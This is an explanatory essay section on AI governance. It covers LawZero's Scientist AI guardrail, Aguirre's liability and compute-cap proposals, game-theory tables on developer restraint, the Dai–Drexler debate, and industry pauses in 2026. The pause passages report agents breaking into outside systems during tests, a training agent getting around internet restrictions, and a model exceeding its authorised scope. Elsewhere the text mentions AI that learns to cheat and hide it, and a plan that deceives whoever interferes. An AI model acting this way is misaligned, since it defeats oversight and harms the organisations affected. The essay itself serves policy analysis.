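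Those figures are invented, and the proof does not supply real ones. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because a predictor could cause a catastrophe only by underestimating danger across many questions in a coordinated way. They argue that *C* is small because training never rewards that coordination. Both arguments are plausible but need to be tested with experiments, which LawZero has proposed.

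The safety case covers less than a customer might assume. Bengio and colleagues state what the data preparation must achieve, but have no finished algorithm for it. They also exclude from the safety case deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, hostile prompts, groups of interacting predictors, and agents that people build on top of the predictor. The last exclusion matters most here because many customers want the work done, not just a forecast.

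LawZero proposes to put the actions in separate software that people can inspect, and to have the predictor check each action before it happens. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes extending the system to agents as a direction of LawZero's current research. This is a sensible response to demand for agents, but it means that even the leading project to build AI without agency expects to supply part of an agent.

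Under these restrictions, developers would have to stop rewarding a system for the results of its actions, which is how they train coding agents. Bengio also thinks a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. LawZero would therefore need to train its system on the same scale as the leading companies, which is expensive. If checking an action took as much computing as proposing it, the guardrail would also double the cost of running the agent.

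LawZero began with about $30 million. In July 2026 NVIDIA donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) said would help it train and test the main components at scale. Two months later, Canada and Germany committed up to CAD 300 million. The money will help pay for a Berlin office and a computing partnership in Canada, according to *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026).

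Canada's share is $150 million, and Germany's is €100 million. Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026) reports that the same Canadian budget includes an investment of up to $1.6 billion in Cohere, which sells general language models to businesses. The government gets equity in Cohere, so the two sums aren't directly comparable, but Cohere, the conventional developer, could receive more than ten times as much.

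LawZero lists papers on its research page but still describes guardrails and scientific discoveries as things it expects from Scientist AI. In CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers*, Bengio says faster progress has led LawZero to adopt shorter-term goals. It now wants to demonstrate a way to train AI without almost systematically teaching it to cheat and hide the cheating. By late 2026, LawZero had money, a design and a conditional proof, but it had not shown that Scientist AI could compete with a leading agent.

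### Barring the dangerous combination

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would leave developers free to choose a design but restrict one combination of properties. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that the worst risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. He would allow systems that clearly lack one of the three:

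- a personal assistant that is general and autonomous but weak
- a self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow
- a highly capable general system that answers questions and can do little by itself

He proposes strict liability for anyone who creates or operates a system with all three properties. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product does even if nobody can prove the company was careless. A system that lacked one of the properties would qualify for a *safe harbour*, where ordinary fault rules would apply. A developer could also qualify by showing that a more powerful system was safe and controllable. Later, developers would need a licence from regulators before building the most capable systems.

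As a backstop, governments would cap the computation used for AI. Aguirre suggests a limit of 10²⁷ arithmetic operations for everything that goes into a model's output, including training, and 10²⁰ operations per second for running it. He considers this enforceable because very few companies make advanced AI chips or the machines that produce them. Timing a chip's reply to a coded message could also verify its location. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds would show that the chip is within 300 kilometres of the sender.

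The cap would weaken over time. Aguirre cites a finding that the computing needed to reach a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable systems improved at that rate, then after three years a developer could stay within the cap and build a system that today would need about 16 times as much computing as the cap allows (2.5³). He accepts that governments might have to lower the cap or replace it with rules about what a system can do.

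None of Aguirre's three properties concerns whether an agent's goal has an end. A weak agent that traded cryptocurrency indefinitely could qualify for his safe harbour, while the developer of a highly intelligent general agent that did one bounded job would first have to demonstrate that it was safe and controllable. He probably chose these properties for practical reasons, since a court can examine a system's abilities and permissions more easily than its goals.

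He believes that people can get almost everything they want from what he calls Tool AI. That may be true for a user who wants answers. A company that leaves a coding agent to work for hours would lose more, because the agent is already broad and acts with little supervision, and each gain in ability brings it closer to the restricted combination. The company could keep the ability by restoring human approval, but it would then face the wages and delays described earlier.

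Microsoft has proposed a voluntary version of a similar idea. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, published *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*. He wanted very capable systems that work within limits on particular problems, such as medical diagnosis, and he rejected the aim of building an unbounded, highly autonomous entity. His essay stated an intention but set no enforceable limit. Later that month Microsoft announced Agent 365, a product that helps companies track and control large numbers of AI agents, so it was preparing to supervise agents rather than do without them.

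### When restraint is stable

Aguirre thinks no developer can easily stop alone. An invented example shows why. Two developers each choose between selling bounded tools and building a general agent. If both sell tools, each earns 5. If only one builds an agent, it earns 9 and its rival earns 2. If both build agents, each earns 6, because agents enlarge the market. But every agent might cause an accident that hurts the whole industry, so each agent built lowers each developer's expected earnings by 2. The table shows what remains after those losses.

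| Illustrative payoffs | B sells tools | B builds an agent |
|---|---|---|
| **A sells tools** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 7 |
| **A builds an agent** | A gets 7, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B sells tools, A can raise its payoff from 5 to 7 by building an agent. If B builds an agent, A can raise its payoff from 0 to 2 by doing the same. B faces the same choice, so both build agents and get 2 each, although each would have got 5 if both had sold tools.

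Liability can change this even if the developers don't trust each other. Suppose that each agent's builder must also pay an expected 3 for harm to the public. A lone builder then gets 4 instead of 7, which is less than the 5 from selling tools. If the rival has already built an agent, building another yields −1, while selling tools yields 0. Selling tools is now better in both cases, and would be with any expected charge above 2.

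The charge has to apply to both developers. If only A's country imposes it, B still builds an agent and gets 7, while A sells tools and gets nothing. This is why Aguirre wants governments to stop companies, and wants international agreements to stop governments.

*Verification* works differently. Suppose that the developers agree to sell tools, and that each will build an agent as soon as it discovers the other doing so. A cheat gets 7 until the rival finds out and 2 afterwards. If the cheating stays hidden for a fraction *f* of the period, it pays when

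7*f* + 2(1 − *f*) > 5, which means *f* > 0.6.

Cheating is therefore unprofitable if inspectors find the agent in the first 60% of the period. But inspectors can't bring about the agreement itself, because once both developers are building agents, the first to stop sees its payoff fall from 2 to 0.

A *shared fear of accidents* may also help. If the expected loss from an agent rises from 2 to 5, a lone builder gets only 4 and would rather sell tools. If a rival is already building an agent, the choice depends on whether a second agent adds to the danger. If it doubles the danger, the second developer still prefers tools. If one agent is enough to cause the whole disaster, a second adds no risk, and the second developer gets 1 by building it instead of −3 by selling tools. In that case, a developer who believes that someone else will build the dangerous system has no reason to hold back, however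 much it fears an accident.

Better tools would make an agreement easier to keep. If two tool sellers could earn 8 each, neither would gain by breaking the agreement to earn 7. Bengio and colleagues similarly expect countries to agree on limits more readily if they can get many of the benefits of AI safely.

### The prize for being first

The table assumes that a lone builder wins customers. In 2019 Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI risk, suggested that it might gain far more than customers. Drexler had argued that developers would have extremely capable services before anyone built a general agent, giving them a period of "unopposed preparation" in which to build defences. Dai questioned whether there would be such a period, because anyone with these services could connect them into an agent, or use them to design one, as soon as they became available.

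Drexler thought that nobody would have a compelling reason to build a general optimiser, because services could do the same work. Dai answered that the chance to take over the world before others had prepared would be a compelling reason for many people. If the lone builder in the table earned 100 instead of 9, liability would have to exceed 93 to deter it, and cheating would be worthwhile if it stayed hidden for just over 3% of the period. These figures understate the difficulty, because a rival facing a decisive lead may be unable to respond when it discovers the cheating.

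One reply to Dai was that an agent would be barely more capable than a large collection of services, so its owner would gain no such lead. Dai doubted that Drexler could rely on this argument, because Drexler had written at length about special defences against agents.

The discussion then turned to how hard an agent would be to assemble. Someone could build one from two bounded parts by connecting a planner that thinks for an hour to an executor that carries out the next step. Dai pointed out that a plan to cure cancer could include deceiving anyone who might interfere. A person could read such a plan and reject it, but Dai imagined someone in a hurry removing that check. His opponent conceded that bounded parts did not rule out a dangerous plan, but thought the danger would be easier to deal with in a plan that people could inspect than inside a single agent.

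Dai's objection is convincing if a lead can be decisive. The economic arguments for services are based on the value of services to ordinary customers, and a government or company seeking domination is not one. The objection is weaker if rivals catch up quickly. Bengio told CBS News that models can leak and that others can copy the methods. He counts both as dangers, but they would also shorten a lead.

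Drexler offers two further reasons for restraint in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*. He argues that nobody can be justifiably confident of winning a race, because rivals may have secret abilities and nobody knows how a conflict between AI systems would end. He also expects AI to create such abundance that a larger share would add little value. Suppose two countries have equal resources and AI could multiply the total by 1,000. Each would keep half if they cooperated. A country that raced instead could get 90%, but it might end up with only what it has today.

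If every unit of resources is equally valuable to that country, racing is worthwhile as long as the risk of losing the expansion is below about 44%. Drexler instead assumes that each doubling of resources adds the same value, so value grows with the logarithm of resources. Cooperation is then worth ln 1,000, or 6.9, and a successful race is worth ln 1,800, or 7.5, so racing is worthwhile only if that risk is below about 8%.

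This calculation leaves out fear of the other side. A country may race because it expects a rival with 90% of the resources to attack it, not because it wants 90% for itself. Drexler accepts that abundance doesn't remove this problem. He would combine abundance with defences strong enough to make attacks pointless and inspections that can detect threats without exposing every secret.

### What current rules reward

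European law gives bounded systems a modest advantage. The EU's AI Act regulates AI mainly by what people use it for, and its strictest duties short of a ban fall on "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants. A system that performs only a narrow procedural task is usually exempt from those duties, while developers of high-risk systems must make human oversight possible. However, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by the National Law Review in 2026, reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Aguirre also objects that the Act does not treat AGI or superintelligence as an unacceptable risk, and that it can restrict a system's use in Europe but not its development elsewhere.

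The United States has no comparable federal law. Approving medical devices for a stated use favours narrow products, but only in medicine. In September 2026 six technology companies signed an accord with the White House that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and its measures cover how a company supervises its AI, not whether it builds tools or agents.

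### The pauses of 2026

Developers have paused work temporarily, but Anthropic has been reluctant to promise to do so. In February 2026 the company dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic's position matches that of the developer in the table whose rival is already building an agent and who would lose by stopping first.

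That summer both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work anyway, after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Six days later it began to release GPT-6 Astra, a general model.

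OpenAI's next pause was more directly about freedom to act. On 20 September an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, a Press Trust of India report from 2026, says that OpenAI then decided to pause all other work in which its most capable models used tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents, in which agents had probed US government websites. In effect, the pause temporarily removed the software that makes OpenAI's models agents. OpenAI intended to resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards.

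OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the scope its operators had authorised, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Shelving it made both safety and commercial sense, because a customer who limits an agent to one folder or one budget needs it to respect the limit.

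These decisions fit the liability version of the table better than the version with an agreement. After an accident, a company faces investigations, angry customers and the cost of repairs, so it has its own reasons to stop, whatever its rivals do. A few weeks' delay also does a company much less harm than leaving the market for agents to a competitor. The pauses are therefore good evidence that developers will delay a general agent they can't control, but little evidence that they will build something else.

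In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to having such evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators with enough access could provide the verification that an agreement needs, but Amodei was asking the industry to control its speed, not to limit itself to narrow tools. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published between the company's two pauses, kept the target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Bengio told CBS News that most computing resources were still going into training future models rather than using existing ones.
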